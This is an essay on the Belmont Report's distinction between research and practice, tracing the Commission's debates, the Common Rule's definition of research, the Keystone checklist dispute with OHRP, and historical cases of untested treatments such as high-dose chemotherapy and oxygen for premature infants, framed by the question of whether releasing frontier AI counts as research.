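# The Belmont Distinction Between Research and Practice, and Whether Releasing Frontier AI Is Research

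## How research was separated from practice

In the United States, a university researcher usually needs a review committee's approval to test a chatbot on 100 people, but a company may release the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without asking any such committee. This difference goes back to a distinction between research and practice that a federal commission set out in the Belmont Report in the 1970s.

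The Belmont Report is a short statement of ethical principles for research on human beings. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, a temporary body of eleven members that Congress created in 1974, finished writing it in September 1978, and the federal health department published it in April 1979. Most readers know the report for three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. But it begins by distinguishing research from practice, because the commissioners had to say which activities were research before they could say how researchers should treat people. Broadly, research aims at knowledge that will hold beyond the people who take part, while practice aims to help a particular patient or client. A committee must review research before it begins, but US law has no general equivalent for practice.

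### Tuskegee and the Senate hearings

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to observe the untreated disease. Officials let the men believe they were receiving care. When penicillin became available in the 1940s, the investigators withheld it so that the study could continue, and it ran until the press exposed it in 1972. The Belmont Report uses the study as an example of injustice in choosing subjects, because poor rural men bore the burden of research on a disease that affects every part of the population.

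Participants disagree about how much Tuskegee mattered at the time. Robert Cooke, a pediatrician who helped draft the 1974 law and then served on the Commission, told HHS in a 2004 oral history that the study probably upset Congress more than anything else. He also recalled a trial in which investigators gave Mexican American women dummy pills in place of contraceptives, and the Willowbrook institution in New York, where researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to residents with intellectual disabilities. Robert Levine, the Yale physician who wrote the Commission's papers on the boundary question, was interviewed the same month by HHS's Office for Human Research Protections. In that interview, *Robert Levine*, he said that the Nazi experiments were the standard example of evil in research in the 1970s, and that Tuskegee took that place only later. Both men were speaking almost thirty years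 afterwards. Their accounts may well be compatible, since Cooke had Congress in mind and Levine the Commission.

The hearings that led to the Commission covered ordinary medical practice as well as research scandals. Senator Edward Kennedy held them from February to July 1973 as chairman of the Senate's health subcommittee. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) reconstructs the hearings and the Commission's own debates from the record. Tom Beauchamp had himself written a background paper for the Commission. In his opening statement, Kennedy said that ordinary doctors had almost unlimited freedom in treating patients, which encouraged them to adopt new techniques that nobody yet understood well. He wanted research to validate an innovation before it entered general use, and he asked whether the country could tolerate a system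 in which the individual physician alone judged the safety of an experimental procedure.

Kennedy asked Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, to name the hardest problems the future commission would face. Katz replied with a question: "what are the boundaries between research and therapy?" He had noticed that investigators increasingly called their studies therapy, because the existing guidelines covered only experiments. No one else among the dozens of witnesses spoke of "boundaries". Beauchamp and Saghai think Katz's answer is probably the source of the wording in the National Research Act of July 1974, which directed the Commission to consider the boundaries between research and the accepted and routine practice of medicine.

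Congress used one phrase to refer two concerns to the Commission. Doctors were using untested treatments without outside review, on the theory that what passes between doctor and patient is private, and investigators were avoiding review by relabeling their research as practice. A definition of research could address the relabeling but could do little about the untested treatments, and the Commission spent much of its time on that problem.

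### From a blurred line to a strict one

Levine's first paper on the subject, dated July 14, 1975, opens *The Belmont Report, Appendix Volume I*, published by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Levine thought it fortunate that the law did not demand sharp definitions, since even a superficial look would show "the impossibility of describing mutually exclusive subsets" of research and practice. In his view, some activities were purely one or the other, but a great many were mixed, open to honest dispute, or likely to confuse the person receiving them.

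In one of Levine's examples, a doctor who sees a patient with a rare disease orders more tests than the patient needs, because the extra results will make a publishable case report. Perhaps two or three of a hundred procedures in such a case are research, and Levine thought the patient should know which ones. In another example, doctors already accept two drugs for the same condition. Prescribing either drug is practice, but a study that compares them is research, even though each patient gets a treatment that he or she might have received anyway. Levine also listed changes to the health system, including prepaid group practices, new kinds of health worker, and computer systems that could order tests or carry out treatment decisions without consulting a physician. He asked at what point such a change stops being experimental.

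Levine had no doubt that the distinction mattered, though it was hard to draw, and his reason remains the main moral argument for treating research separately. A patient can ordinarily assume that the doctor is acting for the patient's good, and so can leave decisions to the doctor and take them back at any time. An investigator wants new knowledge and may come to put that ahead of the subject's welfare. The subject is always at least partly a means to someone else's end. For that reason, Levine wrote, a subject "can almost never confidently delegate decision-making authority to an investigator". Because the argument is based on the investigator's divided loyalty, it would hold even if the study were perfectly safe.

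According to Beauchamp and Saghai, the commissioners were alarmed to learn how many treatments in everyday use had never been adequately tested. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress "lost its way" when it wrote the boundaries mandate by assuming that research was inherently more dangerous than normal practice. He and others thought that some practice, especially innovative therapy, could be riskier than a well-designed study.

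In February 1976 the Commission met for four days at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center and reversed its position on how research relates to practice. A subcommittee under Donald Seldin, who chaired internal medicine at the University of Texas at Dallas, drafted three successive statements on boundaries. Its members now held that research and accepted practice were independent classes of activity, which might coexist but did not "reside along a continuum". Beauchamp and Saghai call this the segregation model. The Commission did not work on the statement for a year. In December 1977 it was placed word for word at the front of the draft report, and later editing cut it from four pages to four short paragraphs.

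The new term "generalizable knowledge" helped make the strict line possible. Levine had defined research by the intent to develop new knowledge, with a proviso to exclude ordinary diagnosis, which also produces new knowledge, but only about one patient. The behavioral scientist Joseph Brady objected to the use of intent because, as Levine recalled, behaviorists do not accept that intent exists. The commissioners excluded diagnosis by specifying that the knowledge must be generalizable, the kind that scientists express in theories, principles and statements of relationships. A blood test that tells a doctor what is wrong with one patient does not produce such knowledge. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, the commissioners hardly debated the phrase, and neither they nor later regulators analyzed it carefully.

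Another, practical reason was that review committees would use the definition, and they had to decide whether each project fell under their authority. They could not decide this from a spectrum running from pure research to pure practice. By the end, the commissioners had decided that a clear account of research was enough, however practice might be defined.

The Commission also had a political reason to leave medical practice alone. Cooke told his colleagues more than once that Congress had written the boundaries language with unsupervised innovative therapy in mind, but could not have given them authority over medical practice. In September 1975 he said that such a mandate would have raised so much opposition in Congress and organized medicine that "this Commission never would have been born". At the Belmont meeting he added that a bill providing for the investigation of practice would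 never have left committee. These remarks, from transcripts of the time, are good evidence of what Cooke believed, but it is harder to know whether the medical profession would have killed a broader law, since nobody proposed one. Political caution explains why the Commission left practice alone better than it explains the sharpness of the line between research and practice, which owes more to the needs of the review committees.

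The drafts support this reading. A passage in early versions gave hospital boards, professional societies and similar bodies a duty to develop ways of systematically appraising techniques already in use but insufficiently validated. The final boundaries section omits the passage, but a limited version appears in the Commission's report on federally supported health services, which OHRP lists under the same date as the Belmont Report, September 30, 1978.

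Levine also came to accept the strict view. In 2004 he told OHRP that the Commission had told Congress that "there is no boundary". He compared Congress's request to asking for the boundary between North Dakota and Nebraska, which do not touch. He said the confusion arises when someone does research on a practice.

### The text of 1978

Beauchamp and Saghai reduce the boundaries section to five conditions. An intervention counts as practice, for the most part, when

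- its purpose is to provide diagnosis, preventive treatment or therapy;
- its design aims solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client; and
- it has a reasonable expectation of success.

An activity counts as research when

- a formal protocol lays out a way to test a hypothesis (typical, though not necessary for every kind of research); and
- it has an organized design to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge (always necessary).

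The words "for the most part" entered the draft only in April 1978. Commissioners and staff were worried about vaccination, blood donation, organ transplants, and the use of tranquilizers on patients in mental institutions, all of which doctors perform partly or wholly for the benefit of someone other than the person they treat. A definition of practice that required benefit to the individual alone would have excluded them. The commissioners did not want to reopen what they called the philosophy of practice, so they added the qualifier and a footnote instead.

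Whether an activity needs review therefore depends almost entirely on the definition of research. The definition of practice describes typical cases, and an activity that is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge stays outside review whether or not it meets the conditions for practice. A doctor who tries an untested remedy on a single patient is not doing research, even if he or she has no reasonable expectation of success. The commissioners made this point themselves, while urging that radically new procedures become the object of formal research at an early stage.

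The Belmont Report's general rule for activities that combine research and practice is that "if there is any element of research in an activity ...". This was the reply to Katz, since an investigator who is testing a treatment cannot avoid the committee by pointing out that the patients also receive care, even if care is the main purpose. But a doctor who gives a new treatment without studying it needs no review under this rule, whereas adding a systematic study would bring the whole undertaking under review.

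In a footnote, the commissioners declined to set policy on social experimentation because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and they recommended that a successor body take it up. Donald Campbell and Joe Cecil, social scientists at Northwestern University, had used the term in a paper for the Commission to mean experiments outside the laboratory that evaluate governmental or other social interventions. Cooke had also wanted the 1974 law to cover educational research, because he believed it could do children as much psychological harm as a physical study, but the law did not cover it.

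In distinguishing research from practice, the Commission claimed only that one can tell which part of a mixed activity is research. Later readers have credited it with several conclusions it never reached. It did not conclude that research is riskier than practice, that patients are less vulnerable than research subjects, that practice always serves the individual patient alone, or that doctors must keep research and treatment apart. It also did not conclude that practice can do without regulation comparable to that of research. Beauchamp and Saghai show that the members debated this, leaned toward stronger oversight of practice, and took no position on it in the Belmont Report.

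### Review, consent, exemption and waiver

The distinction is now part of a set of federal rules called the Common Rule because many agencies share them. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted the rules in 1991 and revised them heavily in 2017, with compliance due from January 2019. The Common Rule governs federally supported research on human subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples by dealing with that person, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses.

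Research therefore usually comes under the rules because it receives federal money, although many universities apply the same procedures to all their research as a matter of policy. In a paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *The Belmont Report, Appendix Volume II*, two of the Commission's advisers, Campbell and Cecil, recommended that the rules also cover their own field, the evaluation of social programs, regardless of who ran or funded the work, including profit-making research groups. They conceded that enforcement works best when it is tied to funding, and that some commercial and private political opinion research might escape the rules.

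The committee that reviews a study, called an institutional review board (IRB), reads the plan before the study starts and can approve it, demand changes or refuse it. Its members ask whether the researchers have kept risks to subjects as low as the design allows, whether the likely benefits justify those risks, whether subjects are chosen fairly, and whether they will give proper consent. Members are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the findings. Levine told OHRP that this limit was a concession to social scientists, who feared that board members would veto research because they disliked the policies it might support.

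Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning the study's purpose, what will happen to them, and the possible risks and benefits. They must be free to refuse or leave. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a signed form is not enough if the subject could not understand it.

A study carries minimal risk if researchers expect it to cause no more harm or discomfort than people face in daily life or routine examinations. Much of the rule's flexibility depends on this threshold. An IRB may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, if the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, and if the researchers could not practicably do the study without it. Even when it waives consent, the board continues to supervise the study.

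An exemption goes further and frees a study in a listed category from most of the Common Rule's requirements. Many surveys and interviews qualify, as do some brief, harmless behavioral experiments with consenting adults, so a simple chatbot test on 100 people could be exempt. The university will normally want someone other than the researcher to confirm the exemption. A few categories still require a limited IRB review, mainly to check that private data is protected. Levine thought exemption was the right remedy for fields such as quality improvement, which use research methods in their daily work and which the 1970s definition was never meant to cover. He said that each field wanted to redefine research to suit itself, and that the definitions would have conflicted.

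### What ordinary care and commerce require

Doctors must also inform their patients, and the commissioners described two legal standards for how much they must disclose. One requires the information that practitioners in the field or locality commonly disclose, and the other requires what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding about care. US states are still split between the two. The commissioners judged both inadequate for research. Customary disclosure can't guide researchers where no common understanding exists yet, and someone who takes on risks without a medical need may want to know considerably more than a patient does. The commissioners suggested a standard of "the reasonable volunteer" instead.

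The duty to patients is real. Levine reminded the Commission in 1975 that courts had been finding physicians negligent for failing to disclose enough, and that all of those cases arose from practice. But no independent committee reviews a doctor's plan for a patient in advance, as one would for research, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Hospital committees and licensing boards supervise doctors in a general way, and a patient who is harmed can sue afterward.

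Consumer product law relies even more on what happens after a sale. Drugs, aircraft and some other goods need a federal agency's approval before they are sold, but most products do not. Someone injured by a product can claim compensation under product liability law by showing a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the prospect of these claims gives companies a reason to test what they sell. Courts have only begun to work out how far this law applies to software such as chatbots.

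Users of an online service get terms of service instead of a consent form. The company drafts this contract, and users accept it by signing up or continuing to use the service. Nobody has to check that they understood it. The terms commonly let the company change the service at will and limit its liability if something goes wrong. The Common Rule, by contrast, bars researchers from using a consent form to make subjects give up their legal rights or release the investigator from liability for negligence.

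## The test of intent: what makes an activity research

Whether a project counts as research under the Common Rule depends on what its organizers set out to learn. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Such an investigation can include development, testing and evaluation. The definition applies whatever an organization calls the work, so a program set up to provide a service may also include research.

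### The words of the definition

The regulation does not explain what makes an investigation systematic, so universities write their own guidance for staff. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* mentions a methodical plan, a well-defined question and a complete description of how data will be collected. A nurse who happens to notice fewer infections on her ward has not investigated systematically, but she probably would be doing so if she decided in advance to count them every month for a year. The requirement excludes little beyond casual observation, because managers also plan, count and compare. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* (Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a national health plan that wants to improve its own services and might run a large randomized test simply to avoid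 giving all its members something that doesn't work.

The words "designed to" refer to the plan rather than the result. A study that teaches nobody anything is still research, while a doctor who happens to make an important discovery while treating a patient has not done research. HHS took this view when it adopted the same definition for its privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In its replies to public comments, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces, the department wrote that the distinction between research and a hospital's ordinary operations is "largely one of intent". It also recognized that intent can change, as when an internal evaluation produces a result worth applying elsewhere. The privacy rule then requires the hospital only to document the change, but under the Common Rule, OHRP requires review as soon as an activity meets the definition,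 however it began.

The test depends most on the Commission's phrase "generalizable knowledge", which the regulation doesn't define either. In a draft of the privacy rule, HHS proposed defining it as health knowledge that applies to people outside the population an organization serves. HHS then withdrew this wording as too narrow, because it decided that knowledge can be generalizable even if it holds only inside the organization. It gave the example of a study by the agency that ran Medicare, using Medicare records, with results that apply only to Medicare beneficiaries.

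The National Institutes of Health (NIH), in its staff guidance *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), instead takes "generalizable" to mean applicable beyond the institution that conducts the project. A finding that holds for every patient of a national hospital chain, and for nobody else, would be generalizable on HHS's reading but not on NIH's.

### Four activities the rule leaves out

The 2018 revision lists four activities that do not count as research under the Common Rule:

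- scholarly and journalistic work, such as oral history, biography and legal research, that focuses directly on the specific people it collects information about;
- public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts, orders or authorizes, within the limits of what it needs to track outbreaks, injuries and similar threats;
- information that a criminal justice agency collects and analyzes under a law or court order, solely for criminal justice purposes; and
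- operational activities in support of intelligence, defense, homeland security or other national security missions, as each agency determines.

A biography arguably never met the definition of research, because it concerns one person. Disease surveillance often does, since an agency that tracks risk factors across a state is systematically investigating and learning about a whole population. The rule excludes it anyway, presumably so that health authorities can respond quickly. The four exclusions don't require an activity to be safe for the people involved. They also don't cover commercial product development, so whether a company's tests on its users count as research depends on the general definition.

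### One checklist, three purposes

Risk is not part of the definition of research. A board considers risk later, when it reviews an activity that already counts as research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different criterion for the products it regulates. Marshall University tells its researchers that the FDA's rules cover any experiment that involves a test article, such as an unapproved drug, and a human subject.

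Suppose an intensive care unit introduces a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. Staff must wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with an antiseptic, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer need. The hospital might do this for any of three reasons.

- It wants fewer infections on that ward. Managers count infections before and after the change to check that the rate is falling. This is quality improvement, and the Common Rule requires no review.
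- It wants to find out whether such checklists work in hospitals generally. This is research. The patients are human subjects, because the regulation counts a change to someone's environment as an intervention if investigators make it for research purposes. An IRB must review the plan first, assuming that federal funding or university policy brings the study under the rules and that no exemption applies.
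- It wants both. The research element is enough to require review, subject to the same conditions. If the hospital would have introduced an identical checklist without the study, only the collection and analysis of data may need the board's attention. If it introduced or adjusted the checklist to answer the research question, the board must review the checklist too.

Patients face the same risk in all three cases. The same staff insert the same catheters in the same way, and a flaw in the checklist, such as a step that delays an urgent procedure, would hurt patients whatever the hospital hoped to learn. A study would add risk only if it changed something else, for instance by requiring extra blood tests or creating identifiable records that could leak.

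### The Keystone project

Regulators had to consider almost exactly this checklist in a real project in Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes the Keystone project, which Johns Hopkins University and the state's hospital association launched in October 2003, mostly with federal money. It promoted the same five procedures as in the example above, all of which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Each intensive care unit chose a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, put the necessary supplies on one cart and used a checklist. Except in emergencies, staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step.

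The investigators compared infection rates before and after each unit adopted the program. They did not randomize, because every team wanted the program and wanted to decide when to start. Of the 108 units that joined, 103 reported data, and those 103 had 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

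Without a control group, these figures can't prove that the checklist caused the improvement, particularly as the units were introducing other safety measures over the same period. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline data. But the results were similar in the 53 units that had reported continuously from the start, and the investigators noted that no comparable fall had occurred outside Michigan, so the program probably did prevent many infections.

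The Johns Hopkins board had exempted the project under a category for research on existing records. After a complaint, OHRP (2007) told the university on July 19 that the exemption was a mistake, because the records did not exist when the board received the application. Johns Hopkins argued that its own part was exempt research and that the hospitals were only doing quality improvement. OHRP replied that quality improvement can also be research. It found that the university had conducted non-exempt research on patients and staff without proper review or consent.

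OHRP inferred the purpose from the university's own documents. The application to the board stated hypotheses and a plan to "implement and evaluate" the program, the grant application had the box for human subjects research ticked, and the published article repeatedly called the program a "study intervention". OHRP's letter also quoted the university's assurance to the board that the study posed no significant physical or mental risk, but only as further evidence that Johns Hopkins had planned research on people in Michigan.

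Johns Hopkins then told the lead investigator to suspend the project until a board approved it, as OHRP acknowledged in a letter that November. On December 30, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande called OHRP's action "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times*. According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, the office answered in January that it had not prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care. Its letters support this, since they objected to unreviewed research and did not criticize the checklist. But the finding had led Johns Hopkins to halt all data collection for the project.

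On February 14, 2008, OHRP (2008) closed the case, concluding that the project had changed and no longer needed review. Johns Hopkins had said that the program was now proven, that Michigan hospitals were using it only for clinical purposes, and that the data they sent the university did not identify patients. OHRP added that the original study would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent and for expedited review, in which one or more experienced members can act for the full board.

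The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, called this a reversal but also noted that the officials had not changed their views much. OHRP allowed the work to continue and did not withdraw its finding about the original study.

Later that year the lead investigator, Peter Pronovost, asked about plans to spread the same program to other states. OHRP answered on July 30 that the hospitals would not be doing research, since they were adopting the program because they believed it worked. OHRP agreed that Johns Hopkins's plan to study how the program spread was research. But the university would receive only infection totals, which identified nobody, and anonymous staff surveys, which were exempt. OHRP wrote that in future cases each hospital should consider whether it was introducing the program for a research purpose, or whether anyone had "altered or controlled" it "in some way to answer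 a research question".

A Michigan patient in 2004 and a patient elsewhere in 2008 would have received the same five procedures, but OHRP wanted review only in the earlier case. Hospitals knew less about the program's effects in 2004, but that uncertainty alone would not have made review necessary. A Michigan hospital that adopted the checklist on its own in 2004 without counting infections would have needed no review under the Common Rule.

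### Quality improvement and publication

HHS guidance on quality improvement follows the same reasoning. It is not binding and dates from before the 2018 revision, but HHS says it still reflects OHRP's general thinking. Under this guidance, staff should decide, in order, whether a project involves research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it is exempt, and whether federal funding or the institution's own agreement with OHRP brings it under the rules. Most quality improvement projects fall outside the rules because they are not research.

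In one of the guidance's examples, hospitals are not doing research when they introduce a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and check patients' charts to see whether errors fall as expected. But a project may be research if it introduces an untested treatment both to improve care and to gather scientific evidence of how well the treatment works.

According to HHS, a plan to publish does not determine whether an activity is research, though many people assume it does. HHS reasons that people publish accounts of ordinary work that others may find useful, and that a project can be research even if nobody means to publish it. For example, a hospital might describe how it reorganized its pharmacy without having designed the change to test anything. Unpublished research matters more for protecting people, because if publication were the test, an organization could avoid review by keeping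 its results secret.

NIH agrees about publication but adds tests that are not in the regulation. Its guidance treats a project as research if the evaluation changes care in a way that raises participants' risk, or if staff randomize participants to make a comparison more convincing. By these tests, a clinic that randomized patients between two reminder letters only to choose one for its own use would be doing research. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance's other statements that research aims at knowledge beyond the institution and that methods do not necessarily separate research from quality improvement.

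### How well the test works

Fiscella and colleagues argue that "generalizable" cannot separate quality improvement from research, because nearly every project generalizes to some extent. A hospital that improves care for this year's patients expects what it learned to apply to next year's. A conventional drug trial may exclude so many people with other illnesses that its results apply to fewer patients than those of an ordinary hospital project. In *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives*, Ondrusek, Willison and colleagues (2015) also judge the attempts to separate research from practice unsatisfactory, and describe how Ontario's public health agency sorts projects by risk instead.

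The drug trial is the weaker part of this argument. Its investigators designed it to learn something general about the drug, as the definition requires, even if the results apply narrowly. Large organizations are a more serious problem. A national health plan that tests a service in a few regions and then extends it to all its members learns something about millions of people, all of them its own members. HHS's and NIH's readings of the definition lead to opposite conclusions about whether that is research.

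The test also depends on purposes that people can misdescribe. Fiscella and colleagues note that project leaders may adjust their stated intent to avoid IRB review, or to satisfy a journal that requires IRB approval. Katz described this relabeling to the Senate in 1973. In the Keystone case, OHRP could point to written hypotheses and a ticked box, but it would have had a harder time making its case if the investigators had chosen their words with the regulation in mind. HHS conceded in its replies on the privacy rule that the line is sometimes hard to draw, but doubted that more precise definitions would help.

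There are still good practical reasons to base the test on purpose. Organizers can usually say before a project starts what they want to learn, but the board often has to work out the size of the risk. A test based on risk alone would also send much ordinary surgery to research committees. And patients seem to care about purpose, at least where their records are concerned. Many commenters on the privacy rule told HHS that they did not expect their records to be used for research without their permission, whereas HHS found that people do expect hospitals to use records to check the quality of care.

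The moral case rests on Levine's point about the investigator's divided loyalty. David Casarett and colleagues would treat a project as research if most patients are not expected to benefit, or if it imposes extra risks or burdens to make the results more generalizable. Fiscella and colleagues object that research on quality improvement usually benefits its patients as much as quality improvement does and tries to avoid extra burdens, so the criteria don't distinguish the two. That objection matters less if the aim is to protect people from being used to gain knowledge, since a project that adds no burden may not need the extra protection. By this standard, the original Keystone study was a poor candidate for strict review. Its investigators introduced the program partly to test it, but each unit chose its starting date, and nobody withheld the checklist from any patient to create a comparison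 group.

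## New and untested treatments outside formal studies

The Common Rule's test for research depends on purpose, so a surgeon can try a new operation on her patients without an IRB's approval, as long as she isn't also studying it. Bioethicists use the term "innovative practice" for using a new or insufficiently tested intervention to help a patient outside a formal study.

### What the Belmont Report asks for

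The Belmont Report discusses innovative practice in one paragraph. It says that a significant departure from standard practice "does not, in and of itself, constitute research", but that radically new procedures should be "made the object of formal research at an early stage" to find out whether they are safe and effective.

These two statements are consistent because a new procedure can need to be studied without itself being research. The commissioners gave medical practice committees, the hospital bodies that oversee clinical work, as an example of who should insist on the study.

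This duty has little legal force. Unlike most of the Commission's reports, the Belmont Report makes no specific recommendations for administrative action. The Commission asked the department to adopt the whole text as its policy. The Common Rule defines research but does not require radically new procedures to be studied, so a medical practice committee that never insists on a study does not violate it. The commissioners had no authority over medical practice, so they could hardly have demanded more.

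The FDA closes part of this gap by requiring companies to test new drugs before selling them. But doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes or at unapproved doses, and the FDA does not approve operations. *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, a review, describes surgical innovation in North America as largely self-regulated unless a drug or device is involved, and notes that the terms "significant" and "radically new" remain poorly defined.

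A treatment can therefore become standard quickly. In *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine*, Jake Earl (2019) describes how, in January 2016, Paul Marik treated a 53-year-old woman dying of severe sepsis with large intravenous doses of vitamin C, along with a steroid and thiamine. Nobody had formally evaluated the combination, and she recovered. After Marik had treated two more patients successfully, his hospital adopted the combination as its standard of care. He and his colleagues later compared patient records and found that the death rate from severe sepsis had fallen from 40.4% in late 2015 to 8.5% in early 2016. Randomized trials elsewhere did not confirm that the combination saved lives.

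### Levine's category of nonvalidated practice

In his July 1975 paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, Levine wrote that innovative therapy differs from accepted practice because nobody has tested it enough to meet professional or regulatory standards. In an addendum that September, he defined it by its newness instead. He counted an old treatment as new if doctors used it for a new purpose, at a new dose or in a new combination, as when they began to give aspirin to prevent blood clots.

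Levine later preferred the term "nonvalidated practice" and again treated lack of testing as the defining feature. He reasoned that a treatment should be studied when doctors can't predict its benefits and harms well enough. Often this is because the treatment is new, but an old treatment may never have been properly tested, or new evidence may cast doubt on it.

Mastroleo and Holzer's *New non-validated practice* (2019) separates novelty from validation. A drug that has just passed large trials is new but validated, while an operation surgeons have performed for decades without a proper comparison is old and nonvalidated. The paper reserves the term "innovative practice" for treatments that are both new and nonvalidated. Levine's category also includes the old operation, so it better identifies where patients face unknown risks.

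Levine argued in 1975 that doctors should run controlled experiments while introducing a new treatment, because it is much harder to study once it has become customary. He gave the example of drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962. The FDA commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review them in 1966, and the reviewers reported in 1969 that the evidence for many of the drugs was incomplete. Six years later the FDA was still acting on the findings, and many of the doubtful drugs remained on sale without the missing evidence.

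Levine wanted IRBs to review any substantial innovation as research. Doctors would first use it on a few patients under strict controls, then on more as they could better predict its effects. He made an exception for emergencies in which a patient had no other treatment and the hospital was not equipped to collect data. Ordinary adjustments, such as finding the right dose for one patient, would need no review either. The Commission did not adopt this plan in the Belmont Report.

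### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and this damage limits the dose a patient can survive. In the 1980s oncologists began to remove some of a patient's marrow, give her several times the usual dose of drugs, and then return the marrow. They expected the larger dose to kill more of the tumor.

Early studies without randomized comparison groups looked promising, but they mostly enrolled younger and fitter women whose cancers had already responded to chemotherapy and who would probably have lived longer than average anyway. The drugs were already on the market, so hospitals could offer the treatment without FDA approval. Many insurers refused to pay for it because they considered it experimental, but after a California jury awarded $89 million against one of them in 1993, most began covering it.

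By a common estimate, more than 30,000 American women had received the treatment before the main trials' results came out in 1999 and 2000. Only a small minority of them had taken part in randomized trials. In a large American trial, researchers randomly assigned women whose metastatic cancer had responded to initial chemotherapy to receive a transplant or continue ordinary chemotherapy. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the chemotherapy group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

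The results for earlier-stage cancer were more mixed. *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy* cites a pooled analysis of 13 randomized trials with 5,064 women. Those who had the high-dose treatment went longer without a relapse or other setback, but they did not live significantly longer. The treatment itself killed 65 of them, compared with four women in the ordinary chemotherapy groups. *Role of High-Dose Adjuvant Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation* (Al-Share, Assad and colleagues, 2022) also notes that the large trials found no survival benefit, although some subgroups may have gained slightly.

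Wide use of the transplant outside trials delayed these findings. A woman who joined a trial had an even chance of getting ordinary chemotherapy, while outside the trial she could be sure of getting the transplant, which many doctors told her was better. The American trial took about seven years to enroll its patients, even though the 13 trials in the pooled analysis together needed only about a sixth as many women as received the treatment in the United States.

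Starting trials early would not have been enough if the trials were unreliable. *High-dose chemotherapy of metastatic breast cancer*, a commentary from the time of the first randomized trials, called the previous year exciting for the field. One trial it cited, a South African study of 90 women, reported a large survival benefit. Auditors later could not verify much of the study, and the journal retracted it in 2001.

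### Oxygen for premature infants

In 1942 a Boston eye doctor, Theodore Terry, described a form of scarring behind the lens that was blinding premature babies. About 10,000 children worldwide lost their sight to it over the next decade or so. During those years hospitals gave premature babies oxygen freely, often for weeks, in new incubators that could hold it at high concentrations. The oxygen helped babies who were struggling to breathe, and most doctors saw no reason to limit it.

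Doctors did not consider oxygen an innovation because they had used it for years, so a rule limited to radically new procedures might well not have covered it. Levine's category would have included it, since nobody had tested prolonged high doses in babies this small.

Confidence in oxygen also made it difficult to test. When doctors at a Washington hospital compared high and low oxygen in the early 1950s, some nurses feared that babies in the low-oxygen group would die and turned up their oxygen at night. Eighteen hospitals began a larger trial in 1953. Among the surviving babies, about one in four of those routinely given oxygen developed permanent scarring, compared with about one in fifteen of those given it only when they needed it.

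Starting in 1954, hospitals responded by restricting oxygen for premature babies from birth. But the trial had enrolled babies only once they were two days old, so it could not show how less oxygen would affect them in their first hours, when the risk of death is highest. In 1973 the British physiologist Kenneth Cross estimated from national death rates that about 16 babies had died for every case of blindness prevented. His estimate is rough, since other aspects of newborn care also changed in those years, but it suggests that hospitals had replaced one untested practice with another. The Belmont Report notes, in its discussion of research on children, that research can prevent harm from accepted routines that turn out to be dangerous.

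### The IDEAL framework

Surgeons have developed a detailed answer to the question of how to study a new procedure early. A new operation is hard to test because surgeons keep changing it and get better at it with practice. Levine had warned in 1975 that the results of a highly skilled team might not hold for other surgeons. After a series of meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, Peter McCulloch and colleagues published the IDEAL framework in *The Lancet* in 2009. It is named after its five stages:

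- Idea: one surgeon or team performs the operation on a few patients to see whether it can be done, and reports the failures as well as the successes.
- Development: a small group of surgeons refines the operation on perhaps a few dozen patients. They write a plan in advance, report every patient in order and record each change in technique.
- Exploration: more surgeons learn the operation and pool their results, often from hundreds of patients. They measure how much practice a surgeon needs, and agree on exactly what the operation involves and which results a trial should measure.
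- Assessment: researchers compare the operation with the best existing treatment, in a randomized trial if possible.
- Long-term study: hospitals keep a register of patients to detect late or rare harms, and to notice when surgeons start using the operation on other kinds of patient.

Under this plan, surgeons collect evidence from the first patient onward but do not randomize anyone until the technique is stable. Earl's example of the arterial switch shows why the delay can matter. This operation corrects a heart defect in babies by exchanging the two main arteries. Its results were worse than those of the alternatives for decades before it became the standard treatment, so an early trial might have led surgeons to abandon it.

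IDEAL is voluntary. Hospitals, journals and funders can make it a condition of their support, but a surgeon who doesn't need their support can ignore it. High-dose chemotherapy never had an orderly exploration stage, because many hospitals adopted it for general use while researchers were still trying to enroll enough patients in the trials.

### Objections to early formal study

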